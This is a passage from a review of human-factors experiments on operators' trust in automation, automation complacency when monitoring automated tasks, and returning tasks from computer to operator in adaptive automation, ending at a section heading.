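In Lee's data, the model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the automatic controllers. It also described operators' choices in a third experiment with different faults, in which the individual biases matched people's general attitudes towards automation. These percentages slightly overstate how well the model accounts for operators' choices, because people often repeat what they did on the previous trial, and any model that includes previous use will therefore fit fairly well. The ratings also came from people who had been choosing whether to use the controllers, so using a controller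 may have raised their trust in it, as well as trust leading them to use it.

Raeth and Reising pointed out another simplification, that the model gives trust and self-confidence the same weight. A ten-point loss of trust therefore has the same effect as a ten-point gain in self-confidence. They suggested that separate weights might describe people better.

### Staying with the current mode

Gao and Lee examined an experiment in which 24 people ran the orange juice plant for 38 four-minute trials, and found that most people spent either all of a trial or none of it in automatic control. Percentages like those in the table hide this pattern and make operators look as if they adjust their use of automation smoothly. The experiment included faults that impaired manual control as well as faults in the automation, so it was sometimes better to switch to automatic control and sometimes better to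 switch to manual.

To explain the all-or-nothing pattern, Gao and Lee added a threshold. In their model, an operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence, which follow the actual capabilities of the machine and the person, respectively, with a delay. Operators using the automation switch to manual control when the preference falls below −θ, and those working by hand switch to automation when it rises above θ. Between those values, operators stay in their current mode, much as a workload trigger with two thresholds leaves an aid in its current state.

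The model needed its threshold, θ, to fit the data. With a suitable θ, it accounted for 74 to 79% of the variance in the four experimental conditions. When Gao and Lee set θ to zero in one condition, simulated operators switched back and forth within each trial, and the model accounted for only 6%. But they had tuned the model to the same data, so these figures do not measure how well it would predict a new group's choices.

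Gao and Lee also distinguished automation whose performance operators can always see from automation they can judge only while it is on. An air traffic controller can see how well a radar is working without accepting its information, but people have to use a photocopier's automatic sorter to find out whether it works. Someone who switches off the second type after a bad experience gets no evidence that it has improved, so they may leave it off long after the reason for doing so has gone. In the juice experiment, every trial started in automatic control, so participants saw the automation working every four minutes, which doesn't happen in many workplaces.

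### Repeating Muir and Moray's experiment

Muir and Moray also asked which qualities people look for when deciding whether to trust a machine. They considered *predictability* (whether it behaves consistently), *dependability* (whether one can count on it) and *faith* (the belief that it will cope with situations one has not yet seen). They expected trust to grow from predictability, then dependability and finally faith. Their results suggested the reverse order, according to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a 2018 paper that set out a plan to retest this.

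In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with undergraduates and a reprogrammed plant, and got different results. Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. The students also used automatic control more often than manual control and scored well with it, unlike the operators in the original experiment.

The repeat experiment in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) had only 12 participants, all male students. So small a sample makes it hard to tell which of three related ratings best predicts trust, because someone who finds a machine dependable will probably also call it predictable. Jieun Lee again found that dependability was the best predictor in a later pasteurizer experiment with engineering students and in a study of partly automated driving, which makes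 the result more believable. However, all three studies came from one research group. An error in the original study could explain why its result differed, but a change in the public's experience of machines since the 1990s could explain it equally well.

The later experiments confirmed that trust grows with use and that people regain it after a fault if the machine then works without error.

### Automation that gets better or worse

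A pasteurizer fault interrupts otherwise good service, but some automation changes gradually, for example because a program learns from new data. In an online experiment, researchers tested how gradual change affects trust with 98 people, most of them from Dalhousie University's pool of psychology volunteers. In each of 300 trials, participants saw an automated aid's recommendation and then a brief image of blue and orange squares, and decided which colour was more common. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

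Trust fell in both groups. People whose aid became perfect ended up trusting it less than at the start, although their own accuracy improved along with the aid's. In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was right 70% of the time, and their trust rose for the first four blocks of 50 trials before levelling off. The researchers concluded that people should not start using automation until it is reasonably reliable.

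The advice is sensible, but the experiments support it less firmly than they seem to. Participants never learned whether they or the aid had been right, so they could notice an improvement in the aid only by comparing its recommendations with what they thought they had seen. On a question with two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than chance. The researchers also recruited the second group later instead of assigning people at random to the 50% and 70% starting points. In the first block, the group with the better aid trusted it less. The experiments recorded trust and accuracy but not reliance. The first group's accuracy improved, which suggests that they followed the aid on at least some trials even as they reported trusting it less and less.

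### Risk and repeated failure

The worst outcome Lee and Moray's operators risked was spoiled juice. Victor Riley studied the effect of risk in a series of experiments with students and pilots, completed in 1994. He concluded that people may rely less on automation when an error would have severe consequences and the automation has already proved unreliable. According to Raeth and Reising, danger did not affect trust in one of the experiments until after the second failure.

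Elsewhere in their report, Raeth and Reising make the stronger claim that trust did not fall at all after the first failure. This would conflict with the pasteurizer results, in which trust fell after the first pump fault. The weaker claim would not, because danger might change how people react to a second failure even if every first failure reduces trust somewhat.

Riley also noticed that failure and recovery can have unequal effects on whether pilots use automation. If pilots can do a task by hand, the automation mainly saves them effort, so they have a strong reason to switch it off when it fails and a weaker reason to switch it back on when it recovers. Raeth and Reising report that Riley's data supported this idea and partly supported the view that experienced pilots use automation more than inexperienced ones, even when it fails.

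*Issues Associated with Operator Use of Automation* (Riley, 1995) includes advice for people who design and certify flight decks. The advice covers not only trust and risk but also how complex the automation is, what feedback it gives, and how authority is divided between it and the pilot.

Raeth and Reising tried to add danger to Lee and Moray's equations so that a cockpit computer could predict how much work a pilot would hand over to automation. They set the pilot's self-confidence at 100 minus the percentage of danger, so greater danger makes a simulated pilot use the automation more. They also made danger limit how far trust can recover after a failure, which makes the simulated pilot use the automation less. They chose the weights themselves and tested no pilots, so the simulation cannot show which effect is larger in a real cockpit.

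### Fatigue and optional automation

People may also leave a useful aid off because they are tired. Harris, Hancock and Arthur explored this in an experiment included in Morrison's 1993 report on the Navy program. It had only eight participants, all introductory psychology students at the University of Minnesota, who spent 100 minutes on a revised version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. In two 20-minute periods, starting 20 and 60 minutes into the session, they could press a joystick button to hand the tracking task to the computer. They did the fuel and monitoring tasks by hand throughout.

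On average, the students used the automation for 280 seconds in the first period and 168 seconds in the second, out of a possible 1,200. The drop was not statistically significant, because individuals differed greatly. Their fuel management got significantly worse, with the average error rising from 522 gallons to 1,178, and they reacted more slowly to a red warning light. On questionnaires, the students reported losing energy over the session, but a physical test of fatigue, which measures how fast a light must flicker before it looks steady, did not show the expected change.

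In the first period, the students with the largest fuel errors used the automation more often. In the second, students with large errors seldom used it, although automating the tracking would have given them more time to manage the fuel. Harris and colleagues inferred that tired operators may fail to take help when they need it, and suggested that the system should turn on the automation itself when that happens.

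Eight people are too few to establish this, and the design allows other explanations. Boredom or a change of strategy by the second period could have produced the same results as fatigue. Low use of the automation may also have caused the large errors, rather than the reverse, because a student who chose to keep tracking by hand had less attention left for the fuel system.

The experiment also tested whether a forecast would help people use automation at the right time. In one of the two periods, a bar graph showed the current task load and the load for the next two minutes. Students used the automation for 197 seconds with the graph and 252 seconds without it, but this difference was not significant either. Students who lost the graph halfway through reported a higher workload in the second period, and those who gained it reported a lower one.

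### Do the ratings predict what people do?

More recent experiments give mixed support to the idea that trust and self-confidence determine whether people use automation. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes three experiments with optional automation, one on managing a warehouse and two on detecting hostile ships. People with more trust and less self-confidence used the automation more, as Lee and Moray's model predicts. Making the warehouse task harder did not change use. In the first ship experiment, which had four levels of difficulty, use differed only between the easiest and hardest levels. In the last experiment, how hard the task felt to participants was also related to use.

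Patton nevertheless warned against using trust as a measure of reliance. The dissertation's review of earlier studies found that the two are related, but not closely enough to substitute one for the other. The pasteurizer model helps explain why two operators with equal trust can behave differently. They may differ in self-confidence, bias or what they did a few minutes earlier.

A US Army experiment found no measurable link between aviators' trust in automation and their reliance on it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 active-duty aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four five-minute trials on a later version of the task battery, with optional automation for all four tasks. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.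 The aviators could switch it on unprompted or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance fell below a set level. They answered a questionnaire about their general trust in automation before the trials and another about their trust in this automation after each trial.

Neither trust score predicted how long the aviators used the automation, and neither did its reliability. The type of task did matter when they switched it on without a prompt. Each task came up 68 times in all, once per trial for each aviator:

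| Task | Times aviators switched on its automation unprompted |
|---|---|
| Fuel management | 59 of 68 |
| Tracking | 51 of 68 |
| Communications | 25 of 68 |
| System monitoring | 24 of 68 |

Fuel management and tracking need continual attention, while the other two tasks mostly require a response when something happens. Automating a continual task probably saves more effort, which could explain the preference without any difference in trust. Aviators reported higher workload when they accepted a prompt (an average rating of about 21) than when they did not (16).

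Scores were about one point higher for every additional 10% of the time that the automation was on, but the aviators did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept checking the automation while it was on. If so, they relied on it only partly, and the time it was on overstates how much work they gave up.

The lack of a link between trust and use is harder to interpret. With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. The aviators also had only five minutes at a time to tell 70% from 90% reliability while managing four tasks. Lee and See use the word *resolution* for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and such short trials leave little chance to develop it. The questionnaire also asked about the automation as a whole, while the aviators chose between manual and automatic control separately for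 each task. An aviator could trust the fuel program but not the radio program, and a single score would not show this.

### Skilled work with real consequences

Most participants in these experiments learned the manual task only hours or days before they had to choose between doing it and handing it over. Their self-confidence was therefore new and could change quickly. The Army's aviators were skilled at flying, but the task battery was not part of their job. A plant controller with twenty years' experience may have more stable self-confidence and better grounds for it. The controller may also value manual work for reasons that a performance score doesn't measure, such as keeping in practice.

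The experiments also provide little evidence about how people choose when a mistake could kill someone. Greater danger might make operators rely on a machine because they doubt themselves, or keep control because they will have to answer for the outcome. Their choice may depend on how dangerous the situation feels. Moray made this point to Raeth and Reising with the example of mountaineers, who have many of their accidents on the way down, when they believe the worst is over. Losing points or a small bonus for errors in a laboratory doesn't reproduce the fear of real danger or the relief when it seems to have passed.

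The experiments also differ from flying in their timescale. Lee told Raeth and Reising that the trust equation came from measurements six minutes apart, whereas their simulated attack mission needed a new estimate every twelve seconds. Riley likewise cautioned that both his experiments and the pasteurizer ran much more slowly than military flying, with more clearly separated decisions. A pilot may also use the same autopilot for years without a serious fault, and a three-day experiment cannot show how that affects trust or the chance of missing the failure when it finally comes.

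Participants in these studies also made their choices alone and could switch as they liked. At work, company rules may require or forbid the automation, colleagues may warn a newcomer about it, and a manager may ask why someone turned it off.

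## Experiments on watching over an automated task

An operator who hands a task to automation usually still has to notice when the automation fails. Psychologists study this by making the automation fail on purpose and recording who notices and how quickly. Their early experiments gave conflicting results on whether people catch more failures when they control a system themselves or watch a machine control it.

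### Conflicting early results

The evidence that watchers do worse came mainly from the University of Illinois. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens describe an experiment with 18 male students. Some used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target, while others watched an autopilot do it. About five times in each 150-second trial, the cursor suddenly began to respond differently to the controls, which made it harder to keep steady. The students had six seconds to notice the change and pull a trigger. Those who were steering detected the changes faster and more accurately than those who were watching.

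After three days, some of the students swapped roles. Those who had steered first were better at watching than students who had only watched. Watching first gave those who later steered at most a brief advantage, which had disappeared by the second day. *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) also reported this one-way benefit. The benefit matters for workplaces that automate a job completely, because new operators may never learn to do it by hand.

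Kessel and Wickens thought that people who steer can feel a change through the joystick as well as see it. They tested this by removing the joystick's resistance, according to *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection. Detection did not get worse, so the feel of the stick is probably not the main explanation. People who steer may also learn more precisely how the system should behave, and they can make a small movement to test the system.

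In a 1977 experiment with contrasting results, Ephrath and Curry asked 15 professional pilots to land a simulated aircraft with no view outside. The pilots flew by hand, left the flying to the autopilot, or controlled one axis (such as side-to-side movement) while the autopilot controlled the other. According to Gawron, the pilots missed failures only in an axis they were flying by hand, and took longer to notice failures there.

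In *The Impact of Automation on Error Detection* (1987), Fuld, Liu and Wickens also found an advantage for watchers in a customer-sorting task, although they tested only nine people and each watcher saw a replay of their own earlier session. They separated *sensitivity*, how well a person can tell errors from correct decisions, from *bias*, how willing the person is to report an error. People were more sensitive when they only watched. When they also did the sorting, they were more reluctant to report errors and rated their workload higher.

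Idaszak's 1989 experiment again favoured active control. People who ran a simulated industrial process noticed alarms and out-of-range values faster than those who only monitored it. But those who only monitored also had to watch a video of nature scenes and answer questions about it. Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out in their theory report that the video may have taken more attention away from monitoring than controlling the process did.

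Rouse suggested in 1981 how both sets of results could be right. Controlling a system helps a person notice failures if the controls provide useful clues and the person has enough spare capacity to use them. Otherwise, controlling is extra work that leaves less attention for failures. The Illinois tracking task was fairly simple and gave immediate clues, while landing an aircraft blind takes most of a pilot's capacity.

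Another Illinois experiment, published by Wickens and Kessel in 1980, fits this explanation. Participants did a second task alongside the first. Mental arithmetic made watchers worse at noticing failures, but a second tracking task did not. For people who were steering, the second tracking task did more harm. Automation had changed which kinds of extra work interfered with noticing failures, as Wickens's theory of separate mental resources would predict.

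By 1990 the evidence that automation could do harm came largely from steering tasks. In a helicopter simulator, for example, Bortolussi and Vidulich found that an automatic altitude hold improved pilots' performance and kept their workload low, but made them slower to respond to unexpected events while hovering. Parasuraman and colleagues wondered whether the problem was limited to tracking and similar tasks.

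### The 1993 complacency experiments

Thackray and Touchstone, of the US Federal Aviation Administration, had already looked for complacency in a task that involved no steering. Their participants monitored simulated air traffic for two hours, with or without an aid that warned of possible collisions. The aid failed once early in the session and once late. If a reliable aid made people complacent, they should have done worst at the late failure. Participants with the aid responded more slowly to the first failure but faster to the second.

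Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, suspected that the earlier participants had stayed alert because monitoring was their only task. In their study, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand and had to catch any gauge faults that the monitoring software left uncorrected.

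The software's reliability differed between groups, as Prinzel (2002) reports in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*. The software corrected 14 of every 16 faults (87.5%) throughout for one group and 9 of every 16 (56.25%) throughout for another, leaving 2 or 7 for the person to catch. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes, starting at the high level for some people and the low level for others.

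After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability detected only about 32% of the failures, compared with about 75% of faults when they monitored the gauges by hand. Those whose software alternated in reliability detected roughly 80%. In a second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task, and people detected nearly all the failures, whatever the software's reliability.

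The second experiment shows that the failures were not simply too hard to see, and it helps explain why Thackray and Touchstone found so little complacency. The 1993 participants were watching gauges, so the harm is not limited to steering.

The comparison with manual monitoring is slightly unfair to the automated groups. People monitoring by hand could press the key as soon as a pointer moved out of range, but those supervising the software had to wait 4 seconds to see whether it would act. Someone who glanced at the gauge during those 4 seconds and then went back to tracking could miss the failure without having neglected the gauges. The delay can't explain why the alternating group did so much better than the constant groups, because all of them supervised the same software.

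The researchers expected a highly reliable machine to make people complacent. More surprisingly, people did just as badly with software that consistently left 7 out of 16 faults uncorrected. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that consistency mattered more than the level of reliability. Prinzel explains this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*, in which a person forms an early impression without thinking critically about it and keeps it when the same thing comes up again. On this explanation, people decided in the first few minutes that the software was looking after the gauges. Alternating reliability would have kept them from settling on that view.

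The explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not measure what participants believed about the software. Gawron describes a later experiment in which the level of reliability did make a difference, with people detecting more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even with the least reliable automation, they did worse than people monitoring by hand.

The position of the gauges was another possible cause of missed failures. People doing the tracking task look mostly at the tracking window, so they might miss a gauge near the edge of the screen. In 1997 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre. People still missed many failures when the software's reliability stayed at 87.5%, but not when it alternated.

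### Pilots compared with nonpilots

Most participants in these experiments were not pilots, but pilots also missed more engine faults when they supervised the software. Parasuraman's group compared 8 pilots with 12 nonpilots. The pilots detected about 70% of faults when they monitored by hand and about 55% when they supervised the software. Gawron's review gives figures of 70% and less than 40% for participants who were not pilots.

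The pilots' smaller drop could come from their training, since flying on instruments requires regularly scanning many displays. With only eight pilots, though, one or two unusually good or bad performances could change the average considerably. Still, professional experience did not eliminate the problem in this task.

Researchers know less about how pilots divide their attention in a real cockpit, where two people share the monitoring. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, complains that most studies set out to show that pilots fail to look at or notice things, and that very few examine how two pilots monitor together. One pilot might catch what the other misses, or each might assume that the other is watching. Experiments with one person at a screen cannot show which happens more often.

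Prinzel's own experiment found that people with more confidence in their ability to monitor were less prone to complacency, but they made less use of strategies for managing their workload and were more prone to other lapses of attention. In the pasteurizer experiments, self-confidence made people keep a task for themselves. Once they have handed the task over to automation, self-confidence may have mixed effects on how well they monitor it.

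### When the automation fails only once

A common criticism of the 1993 experiments is that the automation failed far too often. Each ten-minute period had 16 faults, and even the more reliable software missed one every five minutes on average, a rate no airline would accept in an autopilot. Such frequent failures could make people monitor better than they would in practice, by regularly reminding them to keep watching, or worse, by teaching them that a missed failure does no harm.

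Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this criticism in 1996 with an experiment in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Many participants who were also doing other tasks missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it near the end of the session than near the beginning. The problem therefore persisted even when failures were rare, and the decline over time resembled the loss of attention that Bainbridge had described in studies of vigilance.

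Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, repeated the single-failure finding in two studies. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring other systems that worked automatically. Those who trusted the systems more monitored them less effectively. Trust was more closely linked to behaviour here than among the Army aviators in the previous section, perhaps because monitoring takes constant effort and people can reduce it without deciding to.

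Single-failure experiments are more realistic, but each person provides only one result, a hit or a miss. Researchers cannot tell whether someone who missed the failure would usually miss such failures or was just unlucky. They also cannot repeat the test, because a person who has seen the automation fail knows that it can, so they need many participants to measure even a fairly large effect. Even one failure in half an hour is very frequent compared with a system that works for years between serious faults.

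What people have heard about a system may matter when they have little experience of its failures. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues tested this in an air traffic control simulation in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (2023). The automation detected and resolved every conflict between aircraft except one. The researchers varied how reliable participants expected it to be at different times. Participants were better at detecting the failure when it came at a time when they expected low reliability. The automation also reduced their workload, but they did no better on their other tasks.

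This suggests that operators can focus their monitoring on the periods when it is most useful, if someone can tell them when those are. A designer may know, for example, that a sensor is less accurate in heavy rain, but nobody can warn operators about a fault that the designers did not foresee.

Detection also depends on how noticeable the failure is. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron reviews, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it steered the aircraft slowly off course. They missed fewer failures when a caution light came on. In 1997, Beringer and Harris found that pilots reacted within 5 seconds when an autopilot rolled the aircraft sharply, but took between 13 seconds and more than 4 minutes when the attitude indicator, which shows the aircraft's tilt relative to the horizon, drifted slowly. Parasuraman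 and Riley list noticeability among the influences on monitoring, along with workload and the automation's reliability and consistency. A long delay can therefore result from a poor display as well as from an inattentive pilot.

### How often should an operator check?

Neville Moray, who had worked on the pasteurizer experiments, and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection in 2000. They argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even an operator who divides attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere. To show complacency, researchers must first work out how often an operator should check the automation and then show that the operator checked less often. Moray later proposed the word *eutactic* for an operator who checks at the best rate, and *sceptical* for one who checks too often.

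A simplified calculation shows why the objection is serious. Suppose that each fault is visible for 10 seconds, and that the operator looks at the gauges at regular intervals, each time for long enough to recognise a fault. An operator who looks every 10 seconds catches every fault, while one who looks every 30 seconds catches about a third, which is close to the detection rate of the constant-reliability groups.

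The extra looks take time away from tracking and fuel management, and under automation the operator seldom finds anything. If 16 ten-second faults need the operator's attention in ten minutes, a fault is present for 160 of the 600 seconds, so an operator who looks at a random moment has a 27% chance of finding one. The table gives the same calculation for the other arrangements, next to the approximate detection rates from the 1993 experiments.

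| Arrangement | Faults left to the operator in 10 minutes | Chance that a look finds one | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by hand | 16 | 27% | about 75% |
| Constant low reliability | 7 | 12% | about a third |
| Constant high reliability | 2 | 3% | about a third |
| Alternating reliability | 7 or 2 | 12% or 3% | roughly 80% |

A check is about eight times as likely to find a fault under manual monitoring as under highly reliable automation. An operator who knows this has good reason to check less often when the automation is on. The drop in the detection rate from 75% to a third could therefore result from a sensible decision to spend more time on the other tasks.

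The rest of the table is harder to explain this way. Operators using the less reliable software had three and a half times as many failures to find as those using the more reliable software, and so had more reason to look often. Yet both groups detected about the same share. The alternating group had fewer failures to find on average than the group with constant low reliability, but detected more than twice as large a share. If all participants were dividing their attention sensibly, these differences should have been smaller or reversed. The pattern is evidence against a purely rational explanation, but it doesn't establish how often any group should have looked.

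In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson built a model that assigns a penalty to each pattern of looking at the tasks, and applied it to data from an earlier experiment. The best pattern in their model did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People whose automation was constantly highly reliable monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty than the others, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this improvement inconsistent with complacency.

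The improvement is evidence against the idea that people gradually monitor less as they get used to reliable automation. It is weaker evidence against complacency in Moray's sense, because someone can check too seldom throughout a session and still improve. The best pattern of checking under the model also depends on the penalties it assigns. If catching every failure is essential, the operator must look every 10 seconds however rare failures are. If a missed failure results in no more than a few seconds of poor tracking, the best rate falls as the automation becomes more reliable.

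Another of Bagheri and Jamieson's experiments suggests that people monitor poorly partly because they lack information. Participants were more likely to become complacent when nobody had explained the automation's behaviour to them. Like the air traffic experiment on expected reliability, this suggests that monitoring can be improved without requiring operators to try harder.

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey measured checking more directly. Their participants supervised a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis, and the computer recorded which ones the person opened. The participants checked less than they needed to. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, but still not always enough.

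This experiment meets Moray's demand for evidence of what people looked at. It only partly meets his demand for an optimal rate, because the standard was complete verification. Someone who skips the last reading when an aid has been right many times may be saving time at little risk. The task also differed from watching gauges because the aid announced each diagnosis, so participants knew when there was something to check.

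The measurement problem also affects how people talk about mistakes at work. SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, applies Moray's argument to air traffic controllers and notes that the best checking rate is hard to define in a real control room. It adds that "self-satisfaction" explains no more than "complacency", because neither word describes a mental process that would make someone less vigilant. It is circular to call a controller complacent because they missed something and then say they missed it because they were complacent.

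### Attention as an explanation

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. The operator attends more to the manual tasks, which get visibly worse when neglected, and less to the automated one, which usually does not. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice does not prevent it.

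In their model, the operator's experience can strengthen the tendency. While the automation works, reduced checking has no bad consequences, so the operator may check even less. Noticing a failure weakens the tendency, because it lowers trust and draws attention back to the automation. But an operator who has stopped checking may not notice the failure, and so may not start checking again.

This account explains several of the findings. Complacency disappears when monitoring is the only task because nothing else competes for attention. Moving the gauges to the centre of the screen doesn't eliminate it because people can look at a display without attending to what it shows. Alternating reliability may help because the changes keep operators attending to the automation. The account also explains why pilots are affected, since they too must divide limited attention.

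Parasuraman and Manzey extended the explanation to automation bias, which they thought overlapped with complacency and resulted from the same shift in attention. In their view, training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals.

The account does not settle Moray's objection. Giving less attention to a reliable machine may be an excellent policy, and explaining how attention shifts does not show when it has shifted too far. To call a particular operator's behaviour misuse, a researcher still has to compare the harm from the missed failures with the value of the work the operator did in the meantime.

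*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* offers a rival explanation based on learning. It describes a computer simulation of an operator, built from many simple units, that learns by strengthening or weakening the connections between them. When automation deals with the faults, the simulated operator learns not to respond to them. Returning the task to manual control from time to time interrupts this learning. The model could explain why a person might look at a faulty gauge and do nothing, but learning not to respond doesn't by itself explain why people detect nearly every failure when they have no other task. Attention and learning may both contribute. If so, eye tracking would show that people never looked at some of the failures they missed, and looked at others without responding.

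*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports a more recent experiment, in which participants in an air traffic control simulation had two automated aids. A simpler aid highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, and a more advanced one took over more of the work of dealing with conflicts. Participants were less likely to notice that the advanced aid had failed when the highlighting had failed too. The researchers inferred that people had relied too heavily on the highlighting to direct their attention.

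This fits the attention account, since people seem to have neglected the aircraft that the aid did not highlight. It also complicates the common recommendation to add a second aid as a safeguard. Highlighting can help a person catch the other system's failure if it keeps working, but if it fails at the same time, the failure can be harder to catch than with no highlighting. The benefit depends on whether the two aids fail independently, and they may not if they use the same radar data or predicted flight paths.

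## Experiments on moving tasks between operator and computer

People who supervise a task that stays automated miss many automation failures when they have other work to do. Adaptive automation offered a possible remedy because it returns the task to the operator from time to time. Researchers in the Navy program began testing this around 1991 with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery.

The first experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues were adaptive only in a limited sense. They assumed no particular rule for invoking the automation. The software moved tasks at set times without asking for the operator's consent, and told participants when it did so. Such experiments can show how switching affects people, but not whether a system can pick the right moment to switch.

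### Alternating every ten minutes

In the main experiment on short cycles, Parasuraman and colleagues tested 24 young adults, mostly students at the Catholic University of America, in four 30-minute sessions over two days. In each session, participants did the tracking, gauge monitoring and fuel management by hand for ten minutes. The software then ran one of the three tasks for ten minutes, after which participants did all three by hand again. Six people always handed over tracking, six monitoring and six fuel management. The other six had no automation and did an unrelated reaction-time task in the middle ten minutes. The software ran only one task at a time, although a 1993 summary by Brian Hilburn and others, in Morrison's collection of papers from the program, gives the impression that it ran two.

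Pilots can't ignore a function that a computer is running, so the researchers made participants supervise the automated task by silently counting small irregularities, such as the tracking circle drifting away from the centre and back. Each automated period contained four irregularities. When the researchers asked for the count afterwards, participants reported 50% of the irregularities in tracking, 40% in monitoring and 25% in fuel management. They were evidently paying some attention to the automation, although a reported count could also be a guess.

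Automating one task improved performance on the other two. The table compares this gain with the change between the first and last ten minutes of manual control.

| Measure | While another task was automated | After the return to manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 16% better | 6% better |
| Time to notice a gauge fault | 19% better | 8% better |
| Gauge faults detected | 8% better | 4% worse |
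| Fuel error | 7% better | 5% better |

The automated period always came second, and most of the gain disappeared in the third period, when the automation was off. This suggests that participants weren't simply warming up, which would have made their performance in the third period at least as good as in the second.

The researchers also converted the scores to units of standard deviation so that results in seconds and gallons could be compared. Automating tracking improved performance on the other tasks by 0.30 standard deviations, automating monitoring by 0.27 and automating fuel management by 0.49. Fuel management requires the most planning, which may be why automating it helped most.

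These gains were statistically reliable only in the first of the four sessions. Participants kept getting better at doing everything by hand, while their performance with automation hardly changed. By the third session they were detecting nearly all the gauge faults, so their detection rate had little room to rise, but their reaction times could still have improved. Because everyone had trained by hand, Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that people need specific training in supervising automation. Another possibility is that practice taught participants to coordinate the three tasks, as Shallice's theory of schemas would predict, so there was less interference between the tasks for automation to reduce.

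The researchers found no loss in performance when a task returned to manual control. Averaged over the four measures, performance was 3.75% better than before the automation, but participants were still learning, and their improvement could have hidden a small loss. Parasuraman and colleagues also published a shorter account of what appears to be the same experiment, so the two reports are not independent evidence.

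### When the automation stops without warning

Carmody and Gluckman did find a loss in performance, in an experiment included in Morrison's collection. Sixteen men from the Navy's Warminster laboratory worked with either the gauges or the fuel system automated for 20 minutes. The automation then failed without warning, and they did everything by hand for the last ten minutes. After the fuel automation failed, they managed the fuel significantly worse than in sessions without any automation. They had no comparable trouble with the gauges.

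Carmody and Gluckman had predicted this difference because managing the fuel, unlike watching the gauges, depends on knowing what has happened so far. In a second study with 16 other people, they stopped the simulation at an unexpected moment, blanked the screen and asked what had been happening. Participants tended to understand the fuel system less well after the computer had been running it, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

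The loss was significant only in the second five minutes. If people needed a moment to catch up with the state of the pumps, they should have done worst in the first five. One explanation for the delay is that fuel levels change slowly, so an early mistake takes several minutes to affect the score.

The operators in this experiment had been away from the task for twice as long as those in the short-cycle experiment, and they had no warning. Either difference could explain why only they did worse. The distinction matters to designers because they can include a warning in a planned handover but usually can't provide one before a failure.

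### Giving the gauges back

The program's researchers next tried returning a task to the operator to improve monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and others describe the results in Morrison's collection. Eighteen people who were not pilots did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand for 90 minutes, while the software handled most of the gauge faults and they had to catch the rest. One group supervised the software throughout. A second group took over the gauges completely after 40 minutes and returned them to the software ten minutes later. In the third group, the software handed over the gauges, also after 40 minutes, but only to people who had been detecting fewer than 57% of its failures.

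In the first 40 minutes, all the groups detected about 35% of the failures. The two groups that were then given a period of manual control averaged about 62% afterward, compared with roughly 30% for people who had supervised the automation throughout. This advantage shrank over the rest of the session.

Returning the gauges on a schedule worked as well as returning them after a low score, but the two treatments may have been almost the same. Detection averaged 35%, so most people in the score-triggered group probably fell below 57% and got the gauges back exactly when the scheduled group did. The groups were also very small. A comparison of two groups of six has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is at least about 1.8 standard deviations, and few differences in psychology are that large. The experiment was big enough to detect the very large benefit of manual control,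 but not a moderate difference between triggers.

Experienced pilots who took over the gauges on a schedule also went on to detect more failures than those who did not, although the two groups had performed equally well at the start.

To see whether the benefit could last, the researchers gave another group of nonpilots the gauges back twice in two hours, after 40 minutes and again after 70. Detection improved after each return and remained better overall than before the first. The researchers suggested that repeated returns might prevent poor monitoring indefinitely, and that designers could schedule them more often when they need a higher detection rate.

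Returning the task to operators twice in two hours is weak evidence that the benefit would last indefinitely. These operators also spent 20 of the 120 minutes doing work that the automation could have done. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed failure would do and how busy the operator is with other things. The software failed many times an hour, so the results can't show how long the benefit would last with automation that fails once a year.

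### Why a period of manual control helps

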